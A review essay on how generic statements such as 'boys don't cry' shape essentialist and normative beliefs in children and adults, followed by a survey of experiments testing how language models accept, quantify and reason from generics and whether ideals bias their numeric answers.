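Adults pay more attention to the content of generics. They think of a group's features as innate after a series of generics about biological features, but not after generics about social features. They can also understand a generic as describing outside circumstances if the speaker makes them clear, although this often isn't their first interpretation. "Girls are great at maths" might therefore have roughly the intended effect on an adult but backfire with a five-year-old. Rhodes and colleagues reply that a test of one part of essentialism can't rule out an effect on another, and that generics may promote belief in natural kinds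 more reliably than belief in inner causes. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. An adult who thinks of nurses as a real kind of people, without thinking that an inner cause makes them nurses, has a much milder belief than the word "essentialism" suggests.

Neufeld and colleagues point out that sentences with "most" can work much like generics. Rhodes and colleagues answer that parents rarely use such sentences with small children, and that children and adults often remember "most" or "many" statements as generics anyway. This makes generics more important in practice, but it weakens the claim that their form is special.

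A child can believe that Zarpies are born loving flowers without thinking that a Zarpie who prefers crackers has done anything wrong. Haslanger's implicature account gets from this kind of essentialist belief to a norm by adding the assumption that things ought to express their natures. The Zarpie experiments mostly measure beliefs about natures, so taken alone they support only the step from "Zarpies eat flowers" to a belief about Zarpies' nature, not the next step, to "Zarpies should eat flowers".

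### A remark that doesn't fit the scene

An experiment with 157 three- and four-year-olds, *Effects of Generics and Contextual Cues on 3- and 4-Year-Old's Normative Inferences*, is closer to the case of the crying boy. It is based on the idea that "boys play football" sounds like a rule when someone says it to a boy who is playing volleyball, but like a comment when the boy has a football. The children heard statements that either matched or didn't match the situation, and the researchers recorded whether they then prescribed the stated property to new members of the category.

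The children did so more often when the statement didn't fit the situation. But this was true of specific statements as well as generics, so the results only partly supported the prediction. In exploratory analyses, which weren't planned in advance, generics led to more prescriptions than specific statements did, whether or not the statement fitted the situation. A new experiment is needed to confirm this difference.

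These results give some support to Leslie's guess that small children understand normative generics, but they weaken her argument that the norm can't be an implicature. If three-year-olds are more inclined to hear a rule when a remark doesn't fit the scene, they are already doing something like what Felka describes. The effect on specific statements also fits Felka's account, which doesn't tie the norm to the generic form. But relevance alone doesn't explain why generics would have more influence even when they match the situation. If that finding holds up, the generic form contributes something beyond the effect of the mismatch.

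It is also hard to know what three-year-olds mean when they say that a new boy should play football, because some may be predicting what he will do. Prediction is a less likely explanation when children object to someone breaking a rule, as in the single-action experiment.

### Explaining a custom by what is in it

Americans give roses on Valentine's Day mainly because, as the holiday became popular, businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with milder Februaries. Most people asked about the custom would probably say that roses are beautiful. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences*, argue that explanations like this one, which cite a quality of the thing itself, help to turn a custom into an obligation.

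Tworek and Cimpian propose that people get from what is commonly done to what ought to be done in several steps. People usually explain things quickly, using whatever comes to mind, and facts about the thing itself come to mind before facts about its history or surroundings. They therefore tend to explain customs by the inherent features of whatever is involved, a tendency called the inherence bias. For example, people might explain the custom of giving roses on Valentine's Day by the beauty of roses. That explanation makes the custom look inevitable, which makes it easy to conclude that people ought to give roses. Someone who knows that shipping plays a part in the custom can easily imagine giving tulips instead. None of the steps is automatic, but each makes the next more likely.

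To test this, they first gave 122 American adults factual passages about common behaviour, written like press releases. One reported that 94% of Americans eat pizza. They then asked whether it *should* be that so many Americans eat pizza, or whether some other common practice was good, and mixed this question in with several distracting ones. The participants also rated 15 inherent explanations, for example that toothpaste contains mint because the tingle makes teeth feel clean. Those who rated such explanations more highly also tended to think more strongly that things should be as they are (r = .30). Education, fluid intelligence, political views and belief in a just world didn't account for the relationship.

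These people may simply have agreed with everything, so in a second study Tworek and Cimpian asked 112 adults to judge both common and uncommon behaviours, such as giving roses or giving sweaters on Valentine's Day. This time they measured how much each person preferred inherent explanations to historical ones. People with a stronger preference for inherent explanations approved more strongly of the common behaviours, but not of the uncommon ones. When Tworek and Cimpian repeated the study with 168 people, those with a stronger preference also disapproved slightly more of the uncommon behaviours.

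The effect is modest. In the second study, each additional point of inherence bias raised approval of a common behaviour by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone one standard deviation above the average on this bias would therefore rate the behaviour about five points higher than someone one standard deviation below it. Independently of this bias, more conservative participants approved more of common behaviours and less of uncommon ones.

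The relationship was stronger in 80 children aged 4 to 7 (r = .45), who answered questions about facts such as money being green. Part of their inherence score came from questions like whether it would be okay to stop putting candles on birthday cakes if everyone agreed, which is close to asking what ought to happen. But the relationship remained when Tworek and Cimpian used only the children's ratings of explanations, so the overlap doesn't account for it.

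Correlations can't show that explanations cause the judgments, so the last two studies tried to change the explanations. In one, 267 adults filled in a sham questionnaire. Half of them read strongly worded historical explanations, for example that people give flowers because of florists' marketing and not because flowers express feelings. The others read neutral statements on the same topics. The first group then rated inherent explanations lower, at 5.64 on average compared with 6.28. The final study did something similar with 48 children. Tworek and Cimpian report that the results of all five studies fit the idea that the bias fosters "ought" judgments. However, reading about florists' marketing might make people more cynical about customs generally, which would lower their "should" ratings for a different reason.

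This explanation suits generics well, though none of the five studies tested them. A generic names a group and a property but not how the group came to have that property. "Women stay home with the children" doesn't mention the price of childcare or who earns more, so a listener looking for a quick explanation can base it only on women themselves.

### What people call normal

Tworek and Cimpian explain how a common practice can come to look right. What people think is right can also influence what they regard as normal. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, divided 92 people into three groups and asked about 20 quantities, such as how much television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount and the third gave a normal amount. For television, the answers were 4.00, 2.34 and 3.03 hours, so people apparently think the average person watches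 more than a normal amount.

The normal value fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. Across all 20, both the average and the ideal helped to predict the normal value, and the average counted for roughly twice as much. For example, people thought that the average person tells about 24 lies a week, that the ideal is about 3 and that 8 is normal. There were clear exceptions, such as the delay at the doctor's, where people's normal value was 18 minutes, the same as their average and far from their ideal of 4. Perhaps people no longer expect doctors to be on time, but we can't tell from the study which ideals will influence the normal value and which won't.

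Since different people answered the three questions, an in-between value might also mean that some people took "normal" to mean average and others took it to mean ideal, without anyone blending the two. Another of Bear and Knobe's experiments addresses this problem better because it gave each person information about both the average and the ideal. People saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool called a stagnar, for one second each. The tools varied in length, and each had a grade from A to F for how well it worked. Most stagnars were short for some people and long for others, and the length that earned an A was random for each person. Afterwards, some people adjusted a slider to produce a normal stagnar and others to produce an average one.

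The length people considered normal for a stagnar depended on both the average length and the ideal length, and 47% of people put it between the two, compared with 33% expected by chance. When people produced an average stagnar, their answers shifted slightly away from the ideal. People had therefore kept track of the average separately, and brought in the ideal when they thought about what was normal. The average and the ideal together explained only 15% of the variation in the normal lengths, so individual answers were very noisy. Researchers later adapted this design for language models.

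The same mixture affects what counts as a good example of a category. The most average grandmother in Bear and Knobe's materials was 70, baked, read, loved her grandchildren, and sometimes got grumpy and wanted to be alone. People rated a sweet grandmother who enjoyed telling stories and knitting in front of her grandchildren as less average but a better example. If people judge "grandmothers are patient" by thinking of a good example of a grandmother, they will accept it more readily than the grandmothers they know would justify. Bear and Knobe didn't test generics, but an ideal could plausibly enter a sentence that sounds like a description in this way.

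An ideal can shape how someone pictures a group without making them disapprove of members that don't fit it. Foster-Hanson, Ziska and Rhodes (2025), in *How Cultural Input Shapes The Development Of Idealized Biological Prototypes*, found that American children expected a feature to be more common in a kind of animal if it works well for that animal. But the children didn't explicitly disapprove of animals that lacked such features. They seem to have been too optimistic about how common the features are, while still distinguishing how animals are from how they should be. In other experiments, however, children said it was wrong for an animal to behave atypically.

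### Adults and the groups they know

The experiments on children are convincing because they use invented groups. Nobody starts with an opinion about Zarpies, so a change in what children believe about them must come from the book. An adult who hears "boys don't cry" has known the rule for decades. She may be reminded of it, or learn that the speaker approves of it, but her view of boys may change very little. The Zarpie experiments show that generics can help create a new belief, but they don't show how much one more generic adds to an existing belief.

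The harmless habits cause the opposite problem. American adults were fairly relaxed about a Hibble who behaved like a Glerk, but they may not be as relaxed about a man who cries at work. Hibbles have no social role to live up to, and eating the wrong berries doesn't hurt anyone's career. The decline with age may therefore underestimate how readily adults turn regularities into rules when the group is real and the rule matters to them.

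Adults also take the speaker into account. In *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs*, Stephenson, Moran and colleagues tested 448 children and 433 adults and found that the adults were more likely to endorse essentialist beliefs when the person using generics was knowledgeable about the group. A demographer's remark about immigrants might therefore have quite a different effect from the same remark made by a stranger.

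Most research on generics and essentialism has also been done with children in the United States from the racial majority and fairly well-off families. This matters for comparisons with language models, because a model that mildly disapproved of a nonconforming Hibble would resemble the Chinese adults more than the American ones. A researcher who calls a model's judgments humanlike therefore has to specify which population they resemble.

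In the adult evidence, the closest item to a real generic about a real group is probably "most men wear their hair short", from Tworek and Cimpian's second study. The group and the norm are familiar, but the word "most" means the sentence isn't a true generic. The obvious next experiment would compare it with "men wear their hair short" and "this man wears his hair short", with and without a long-haired man in the scene. Adults would then answer separate questions about how many men have short hair, why they do, and whether a man with long hair is doing anything wrong.

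## Experiments on models: which generics they accept and what they infer from them

Researchers have mostly asked language models simpler questions than whether someone has broken a norm. They show a model a generic such as "ducks lay eggs" and ask how acceptable it is, or what follows from it about one particular duck. The answers show how readily a model applies a general statement about a group to a member, and what it takes into account when it accepts such a statement, but they can't show whether it recognises the rule in "boys don't cry".

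### Prevalence against cue validity

Abassy and colleagues put such questions to twelve models in 2026. Six were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Four, including GPT-4.1, were larger models that answered directly, and two were reasoning models, which work through a question before answering. Each model rated 84 generics for which Ryu and colleagues had published human ratings, and 732 from web pages and Reddit comments. Nobody has collected human ratings for the 732, so the researchers could check whether the models followed the same rule as people on them, but not whether they gave the same ratings.

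The models answered the questions that people had answered. To measure prevalence, the researchers asked how likely a duck is to lay eggs. To measure cue validity, they asked how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck. For generics that ascribe a feature to a kind, people's ratings follow Ryu and colleagues' rule, in which the two factors partly substitute for each other:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

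Here A is acceptability, P is prevalence and C is cue validity. Some invented but plausible numbers show how a common property and a rare but distinctive one can score about the same. Suppose that 90% of cars have radios, and that having a radio is little evidence that a vehicle is a car. With P = 90 and C = 0, the rule gives −1.81 + 3.60 = 1.79 for "cars have radios". Suppose also that only 5% of sharks ever attack a bather, but that a fish that attacks bathers is almost certainly a shark. With P = 5 and C = 3, the rule gives −1.81 + 0.20 + 3.48 − 0.15 = 1.72 for "sharks attack bathers", so people should find the two sentences about equally acceptable.

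Models make roughly the same trade-off. Abassy and colleagues estimated the rule's last term, which produces the trade-off, in four ways for each of the twelve models. Of the 48 estimates, 43 were negative, as they are for people, but only 14 were clearly different from zero, all of them negative. The effect is weak partly because of noise, since each model gives a single whole number, while the human figure is an average over many people. When the researchers replaced each small model's estimates of prevalence and cue validity with the average for all six small models, the trade-off became stronger in five of them.

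People accept generics like "dogs are mammals", which place one kind inside another, mainly according to how common the property is within the kind. All twelve models did the same on Ryu and colleagues' items. The relationship was weaker for sentences from the web, such as "rabbits are hind gut fermenters", where the models disagreed about how common the property was. It was stronger for every model on the half of the sentences where the models agreed most.

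### Wings, passengers and collars

Most Canadians are right-handed, but people reject "Canadians are right-handed", apparently because right-handedness has nothing to do with being Canadian. Most of the larger models also reject the sentence, and nearly all twelve models rate the property as not characteristic of Canadians. Almost every model accepted a generic more readily when the property was characteristic, even after Abassy and colleagues controlled for prevalence and cue validity. On Ryu and colleagues' features, those two factors explained only 3–24% of the variation in the ratings of most of the larger and reasoning models. Adding characteristicness and strikingness raised this to 33–50%, though strikingness contributed very little. According to Leslie's theory, strikingness should matter most for rare properties, but no model showed that pattern.

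Earlier models had trouble distinguishing a characteristic property from a merely common one. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) reports experiments first published in 2024, in which 84 people rated different versions of generics. Some rated how true it is that airplanes have wings, and others how true it is that airplanes have wings because they are airplanes. On a scale from −3 to +3, the plain version averaged 2.9 and the "because" version 2.6. For "airplanes have passengers", the averages were 1.8 and 0.6. People evidently think that wings are part of being an airplane and that airplanes usually have passengers. Some psychologists had argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations between words, because the sentences about wings and passengers have the same form.

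Results differed between models. In six older ones, including BERT and GPT-2, Hu and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of "airplanes" with its representations of "have wings" and "have passengers". "Have wings" was closer, but almost all of the difference disappeared once they controlled for prevalence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions as the human participants. At equal prevalence, GPT-3.5's answers barely distinguished the two kinds of property, while GPT-4's distinguished them clearly. The older models took a different test, so the method may partly explain their failure. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the same test, and GPT-4 did much better.

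Abassy and colleagues included a harder version of this test. People think that properties like laying eggs (for ducks) are slightly less common than properties like having a radio (for cars), so a model that relied on prevalence would rate the second kind as more characteristic. Seven of the twelve models rated the first kind as more characteristic, even after the researchers controlled for prevalence, and the two reasoning models did so by the widest margins. The other five showed no clear difference. They may have missed the distinction, or the test may have been too small to detect it, since it had only twelve sentences of each type.

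This distinction matters for norms because people treat barking, but not wearing a collar, as a standard for dogs. A model that couldn't distinguish the two would have to infer a norm from both or neither. Recent models can often distinguish them, at least when asked. Neither experiment tested whether the models also infer that a silent dog is defective.

### Is it true?

Abassy and colleagues also looked for considerations that psychologists hadn't thought of. They had the six small models explain their reasoning before rating a generic, which produced 1,510 usable explanations. They then compared the words in explanations that ended in acceptance with those in explanations that ended in rejection. "Correct", "known" and "fact" were typical of acceptance, while "incorrect", "misleading" and "implies all" were typical of rejection. They then had all twelve models rate how factually accurate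 each generic was and whether it claimed more than was warranted, which they call overreach.

Accuracy was the strongest influence on acceptance in almost every model. On the sentences from the web, including it often doubled the share of variation explained. It also accounted for most of what prevalence, cue validity and characteristicness had explained, probably because a model's rating of whether a statement is true already depends on how common and how characteristic the property is.

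This finding is a little less impressive than it sounds, because "How acceptable is this sentence?" and "How factually accurate is this statement?" are similar questions with the same answer scale, so one would expect the answers to agree. Even so, models rejected up to a quarter of the statements that they rated as accurate. Five of the six small models rejected "knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. Abassy and colleagues suspect that safety training makes small models less likely to endorse blunt statements about harm, but the same models accepted "car crashes kill people". Almost every model accepted "tables are 10 feet long", perhaps because it is a well-formed sentence.

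If a model accepts generics mainly because they are true, it may handle normative ones badly. A model that gave "boys don't cry" a low rating because boys do cry would be right about the sentence as a description, but we couldn't tell from the rating whether it had noticed that the sentence can also state a rule.

A similar effect may already influence the few items about people. The models agree with human raters that most engineers are male, yet they rate "engineers are male" as inaccurate and overreaching. On average, each of the twelve models rejects Ryu and colleagues' generics about people more than the rule predicts. Human raters also do this for "engineers are male" and "teachers are female", but less sharply. One explanation is that developers have trained the models to avoid stereotypes, and that the low accuracy ratings express disapproval. Hoorens and colleagues warn that people,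 too, may call a normative generic false because they don't endorse it.

But almost every model also rejects "lions are male" and rates it as inaccurate, and models aren't trained to avoid bias against lionesses. Leslie's point about books and hardcovers applies to both lions and engineers, because those that aren't male have a rival property, such as being female. To separate disapproval from this effect, researchers would need objectionable generics about people where the exceptions simply lack the property.

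### Pushing on the hidden states

Abassy and colleagues intervened inside the six small models to test whether one rating influences another, which a correlation between the two doesn't show. As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers recorded these points while a model read the question about one factor, such as factual accuracy, for several hundred generics. They then calculated the direction in which the points moved as the model's rating of that factor rose, with the other five factors held constant.

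Next, they asked the model the acceptability question and pushed its hidden state along that direction at one layer. If the model used accuracy to judge acceptability, its rating should rise. Any large enough push might change the answer just by disturbing the model, so they also pushed equally hard in a random direction.

A push of standard size towards greater accuracy raised the acceptability rating in all six models, by 0.59 to 2.50 points. The random push never changed it by more than 0.11. Pushes towards prevalence, cue validity and characteristicness also raised it. A push towards overreach, where a high score is a criticism, lowered acceptability in every model. The directions therefore did not only encode "give a higher number", since the overreach push would then have raised acceptability. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the drop was only 0.11 points, not much more than the 0.06 that the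 random push produced.

Pushing towards strikingness also raised acceptability, by 0.22 to 0.51 points, even though strikingness had almost no effect on the models' ordinary ratings. A strong push can evidently produce an effect that the model wouldn't normally show, so the researchers ran a second version with realistic differences. They took generics rated low on a factor and moved their hidden states, along that factor's direction only, to where those of highly rated generics lay. They did the reverse for generics rated high. Moving accuracy this way changed acceptability by up to 1.8 points, although it made no clear difference in one of the six models, Gemma-2-9B. Moving strikingness changed acceptability by at most 0.07 points. This is fairly good evidence that small models use something like truth when they judge a generic. Nobody ran the intervention on the larger models, which may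 work differently.

### "All", "most" or "some"

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues used their surprisal measure, instead of ratings, to choose between "all", "most", "some" and no quantity word. They applied it to ConGen, a collection they had built of 2,873 sentences from web pages and 2024 Reddit comments, each with its surrounding text. Of these sentences, 970 are generics and the rest contain "all", "most" or "some".

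The measure counts only the surprisal of the property, and leaving out the rest of the sentence greatly changes the results. *Quantifying Generalizations* (Collacciani and Rambelli, 2024) had concluded that models weren't very sensitive to quantity words. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues got the same result when they measured the surprisal of whole sentences, and that measure identified fewer than 1% of the generics as generics. Measuring the property alone identified 34%, or 45% with 128 tokens of preceding text. Guessing would identify 25%, so the property measure is better than chance but still not very precise.

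When they removed the option of no quantity word, "all" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the generics, and "some" was the best fit for about 18%. They call the generics that fit "some" best weak generics, and in a much larger collection their share was as high as 23%. Philosophers usually illustrate weak generics with mosquitoes and malaria, but most of the ones in ConGen are undramatic, like "ocean currents carry water over long distances". The share of roughly one in five is an estimate, because the method makes mistakes. For example, it assigned "some" to "modern day birds descend from dinosaurs", which is true of all modern birds.

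The method also can't identify norms. It gives "most" for "parents serve healthy food", which could mean that parents do this or that they should. The surrounding text might show which is meant, and context did help the method recognise generics. With the preceding 20 tokens (about one sentence), it was around 20% more accurate for generics, with much smaller gains for sentences that contained a quantity word. Text from an unrelated document didn't help. However, the researchers looked only at quantity words and filtered out sentences that contained "should", "must" or "ought", so ConGen can't show how generics compare with openly stated norms.

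A follow-up, *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026), compares thousands of natural generics with sentences that contain quantity words. It finds that models predict the two differently, and argues from this that a generic contains no hidden quantity word. If this is right, a result of "most" for "parents serve healthy food" means only that "most" makes the ending easiest to predict, not that the sentence is about most parents. This fits Lemeire's observation that "men are tough" can state a norm while "most men are tough" can't. If the first sentence were just short for the second, it shouldn't be able to state a norm either.

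### Craguils are murderers

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues also applied their measure to 504 stereotypes. Some were about real groups ("liberals are corrupt", "Germans celebrate with lederhosen and dirndls") and others were about invented ones ("craguils are murderers", "flirels are smart"). Each stereotype came in three wordings: "liberals are corrupt", "liberal people are corrupt" and "people who are liberal are corrupt". The researchers compared two versions of Mistral-7B, a base model and one trained to follow instructions.

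"All" was usually the best fit for negative stereotypes, and "most" for positive ones. With the wording "people who are", "some" became the most frequent best fit for negative stereotypes about real groups. The instruction-trained version also favoured "some" more often and "all" less often for real groups. But for negative stereotypes about invented groups, "all" often remained the best fit, even with "people who are". Instruction training seems to have softened what the model had learned about real groups, such as liberals or Germans, without changing how it generalizes about an unfamiliar group with a frightening property.

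Whether "all" is a sign of prejudice, as the researchers interpret it, depends on how often it is the best fit for ordinary generics. When Abassy and colleagues repeated the measurement on ordinary generics with six other models, "all" was the most frequent best fit for every model. The difference between negative and positive stereotypes is therefore better evidence of prejudice than the high rate of "all". For the real groups, that comparison is uneven, because the negative sentences accuse people of corruption and cheating while the positive ones are about gazpacho and traditional dress. The comparison is fairer for the invented groups, where the negative sentences are about murder and the positive ones about generosity. Even there, people who insult a whole group may just use "all" often, and a model that predicts text well would have learned this.

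Abassy and colleagues found that strikingness had almost no influence on whether models accepted a generic, so danger seems to affect how sweepingly a model reads a generic but not whether it accepts it. This reconciliation of the two results is tentative because the experiments used different models and sentences.

### From ducks to one duck

People who accept "ducks lay eggs" also accept "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, and almost 20% of the time even when they have just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (2024), Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. They generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics, and showed that even mentioning exceptions didn't stop models from accepting the statement with "all". The models also applied generics to individuals,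 as people do, but were less consistent in withdrawing the conclusion when given new information. Other work from 2024, which Abassy and colleagues review, found that models often changed their judgment of a generic after seeing an irrelevant example, or even one that supported it.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this kind of inference more systematically. Given that "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, provided one would drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this default reasoning. The researchers tested 28 models on 20 patterns of it, with 20 examples of each, and repeated many of them with nonsense words like "zarpies" to make sure the models weren't relying on facts about birds.

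Two of the best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 96% of the uncontroversial problems correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Irrelevant information rarely misled the strongest models. For example, most of them concluded that block B is on the table when told that heavy blocks are on the table, that blocks A and B are heavy, that A isn't on the table and that B is red. So the instability that researchers reported in 2024 was already less of a problem for the strongest models of the time. An answer counted as correct if it matched the view of experts on default reasoning. Ordinary people don't always share that view, and often hesitate to apply a generic to something that is already an exception in another respect.

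Asking models to reason step by step, which usually helps, often lowered their accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, though one version of GPT-4o gained 17. In their explanations, models often treated an exception as refuting the generic, or applied a standard of strict logical proof when the task was only to draw a reasonable conclusion. All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason in steps, so the drop may not occur in current ones.

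The models often made a more basic error, treating generics as if they contained "all". Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It doesn't, because a generic allows exceptions, though it would if the first premise were "all cats are cute". On average, the 28 models answered "yes" about 75% of the time with either premise. The researchers point out that some models may simply have tended to say "yes". But a model that treated "women are nurturing" as "all women are nurturing" would apply the stereotype to every woman it wrote about.

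One of the 20 patterns comes close to testing normative readings. The model is told that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, and it should not conclude that Tweety flies. The models got this right 87% of the time. The same pattern could be built from "boys don't cry", "Tom is a boy" and "Tom is crying". Tom is an exception if the generic is a description, but he has broken a norm if it is a norm. A model could answer correctly on either reading, because the question is only whether Tom cries. None of the 20 patterns has a conclusion about what anyone should do.

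### No test of normative generics yet

The sentences in these experiments are also unlike most of the generics that people write. For *MGen*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) collected over three million natural generics from the kind of text that developers use for pretraining. Apart from function words, "people" is the most common word in these generics, though it isn't among the 50 most common words in the source documents. "Women" and "children" are also frequent. The generics average nearly 17 words, whereas the typical test item has fewer than five and concerns ducks, tigers or mosquitoes. Abassy and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to generics about social groups or to generics in context, where normative readings mostly arise.

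No published study appears to have given language models normative generics and tested whether the models interpret them as norms. The closest is *Real Men are Tough* (Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues, 2026). Its title contains a normative generic, but its test items come from a psychological questionnaire with 49 statements about how men are supposed to behave, such as "When the going gets tough, men should get tough". The word "should" marks the statement as a norm, so the model doesn't have to infer that it is one.

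Leonardelli and colleagues first asked five models how far they agreed with each statement. Agreement was generally low, partly because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as the strongest disagreement, and the larger of their two Llama models refused 14 of the 49 questions. The researchers then described two people in a difficult situation. One talks about pushing through without complaining and the other wants to slow down and recover, but the description didn't reveal which was which. When asked which person was more likely to believe that men should get tough, the models tended to choose the man, although the correct option was "insufficient information". This bias disappeared when the researchers called the two people "Person A" and "Person B". Larger models agreed less with the norms but chose the man more often.

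The result shows that a model can reject a norm when asked about it directly and still associate it with men. But the second question is about who holds a belief, so a model could choose the man because it predicts that more men than women believe men should be tough. It could do so without applying the norm to the man or rating him negatively if he wants to slow down.

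## Experiments on models: the common, the ideal and the obligatory

Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of a normal amount of television usually lies between the amount they think is average and the amount they think is ideal. If language models mix the two in the same way, an answer that looks like a plain fact about a group may already contain a view of how its members should be. Some researchers have tested for this by asking models for numbers. Others have asked models which sentences express a duty, and their result seems to suggest the opposite, because several models hardly ever classified a sentence as expressing a duty unless it contained a word like "must".

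### Three questions about television

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 three questions about each of 40 quantities from an earlier study of people. For television, they first asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, then for the ideal number. Finally, they asked the model to be spontaneous and give the first number that came to mind for "the number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day".

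They measure value bias by how far this spontaneous answer lies from the average, and count the distance as positive if it is in the direction of the ideal:

value bias = (average − answer) × sign(average − ideal)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. Dividing the bias by the distance between the average and the ideal puts all quantities on one scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a spontaneous answer of 2.5. The bias is (3.5 − 2.5) × 1 = 1 hour, and the distance from the average to the ideal is 1.5 hours, so the spontaneous answer is two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

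This example shows how the formula works, but it is poor evidence of a bias. The three numbers come from a run at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. In the paper's full table for that setting, the spontaneous answer about television is 3.5, the same as the average, so there is no bias. The paper also reports ten runs of each question at a more random setting, with mean answers of 3.36 for the average, 1.85 for the ideal and 3.25 for the spontaneous answer. By the formula, the spontaneous answer lies only 7% of the way from the average to the ideal, though the paper gives 0.92.

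The argument therefore depends on the whole set of quantities. GPT-4 gave consistent answers for 36 of them, and for 24 of those, its spontaneous answer was on the ideal side of the average. If each answer were equally likely to fall on either side, 24 or more would fall on the ideal side about 3% of the time.

### A model that always answers 3

The answer about calories suggests a different explanation, that the model mostly gave a small number when asked for any number. GPT-4 put the average at 2,400 calories a day and the ideal at 2,000, but the first number it gave was 3.7. The formula counts this as an enormous value bias because 3.7 is six times as far from the average as the ideal is. But an ideal of 2,000 calories can't explain an answer of 3.7. Of the 36 spontaneous answers, 28 lie between 2.4 and 4.6, regardless of the quantity. Thirty of the 40 answers at temperature 0 were exactly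 3.

GPT-4's ideal was exactly 0 for 19 of the 36 quantities, including lies, parking tickets and bullied pupils, so a small number often falls on the ideal side by accident. A program that answered 3 to every question would have scored 26 out of 36, better than GPT-4's 24. This experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that GPT-4's ideals influenced its answers.

The wording of the prompts was also a problem. The question about the average asked how much television a person "watches", while the spontaneous question and the question about the ideal both used the phrase "for a person to watch", which sounds a little like a request for advice.

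Many of the quantities are also skewed in a way that looks like value bias. GPT-4 estimated that the average person cheats on taxes by $508. If most people cheat by nothing and a few by a great deal, a typical taxpayer is well below the average, and so closer to the ideal of 0. A model that accurately described a typical taxpayer would therefore count as biased.

### Glubbing

The researchers' experiment with an invented hobby is much harder to explain away. They told GPT-4 about "glubbing" and listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, usually with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. In the positive condition, they told the model that doctors recommend as much glubbing as possible, and gave high numbers the best grades. In the negative condition, they warned that long hours of glubbing carry serious health risks, and gave low numbers the best grades. The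 neutral condition had no grades in the first version of the experiment, but in a later version numbers in the middle got the best grades. The model then had to pick a number to represent glubbing hours or, in separate runs, report the average.

All the models they tested reported the average almost perfectly, between 44.5 and 45.2 hours in every condition. The numbers they picked were different:

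| Model | Less is better | Neutral | More is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |

In the neutral condition, no model's pick differed clearly from the average it reported. GPT-4's pick moved nearly nine hours towards the ideal when glubbing was harmful, but less than two when it was healthy. The two Mistral models' picks moved about nine hours towards the ideal when glubbing was healthy, but slightly away from it when glubbing was harmful. The paper's table marks Mixtral's shift away from the ideal as statistically significant, although that shift contradicts the theory.

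When Sivaprasad and colleagues shifted the whole list upwards, the answers rose too, so a habit of answering 3 can't explain these results. When people glubbed for an average of 445 hours a week (more than a week contains), the model picked 489 if more was better and 442 if less was better. Skew doesn't explain the results either, since the hours were spread evenly around their average.

The prompt stresses the value and then asks for a number to "represent" the hobby, which a cooperative reader might take as a request for a sensible amount. The researchers tried ten ways of asking, including one that told the model to make sure its number followed the distribution. GPT-4 still picked 42.9 on average when less was better and 47.8 when more was better. The shift also remained when they told it not to pick a number higher than was likely. Asking a model to check the answers didn't help much.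 When less was better, the checking model tended to rate lower picks as more likely to have come from the list.

In an earlier experiment with 1,200 participants and a hobby called "flubbing", the first number that came to people's minds also moved towards the graded ideal. Like the models, they gave a different answer when asked for the average. Models can therefore distinguish a statistic from an ideal, and the ideal influences their answers when the question doesn't specify which kind of number to give.

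### Five hundred quantities

A year later, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) extended the questions about real life to 500 quantities, from graffiti incidents to countries visited. The third prompt also changed to a request for "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day", which matches the question about the average and no longer invites the first number that comes to mind. For GPT-4, ten prompts failed, and in 46 cases the average and the ideal were the same. Of the remaining 444 answers, 304 (68%) were on the ideal side of the average. That is almost the same share as the earlier 24 of 36, but with so many quantities, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

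Thirteen other models showed the same tendency, though the result for the smallest, the base version of Llama-2-7B, was unclear because its share, 54%, was too close to half. Larger models generally scored higher. Among the Llama 3 base models, the share rose from 61% with 8 billion parameters to 73% with 70 billion. Since base models show the effect too, post-training can't be its only source.

The new prompt partly meets the objection about small default numbers, because a model that is asked a plain question has less reason to answer 3. But the researchers published the 500 quantities and the totals, not the 444 answers, so a reader can't check whether the answers still cluster. The total of 304 also combines things people want less of, such as lies, with the many things on the new list that they want more of, such as trees planted and books read. Separate counts would help, because a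 small default number would count against value bias for the things people want more of. If answers moved up for trees as reliably as they moved down for lies, a default couldn't explain both.

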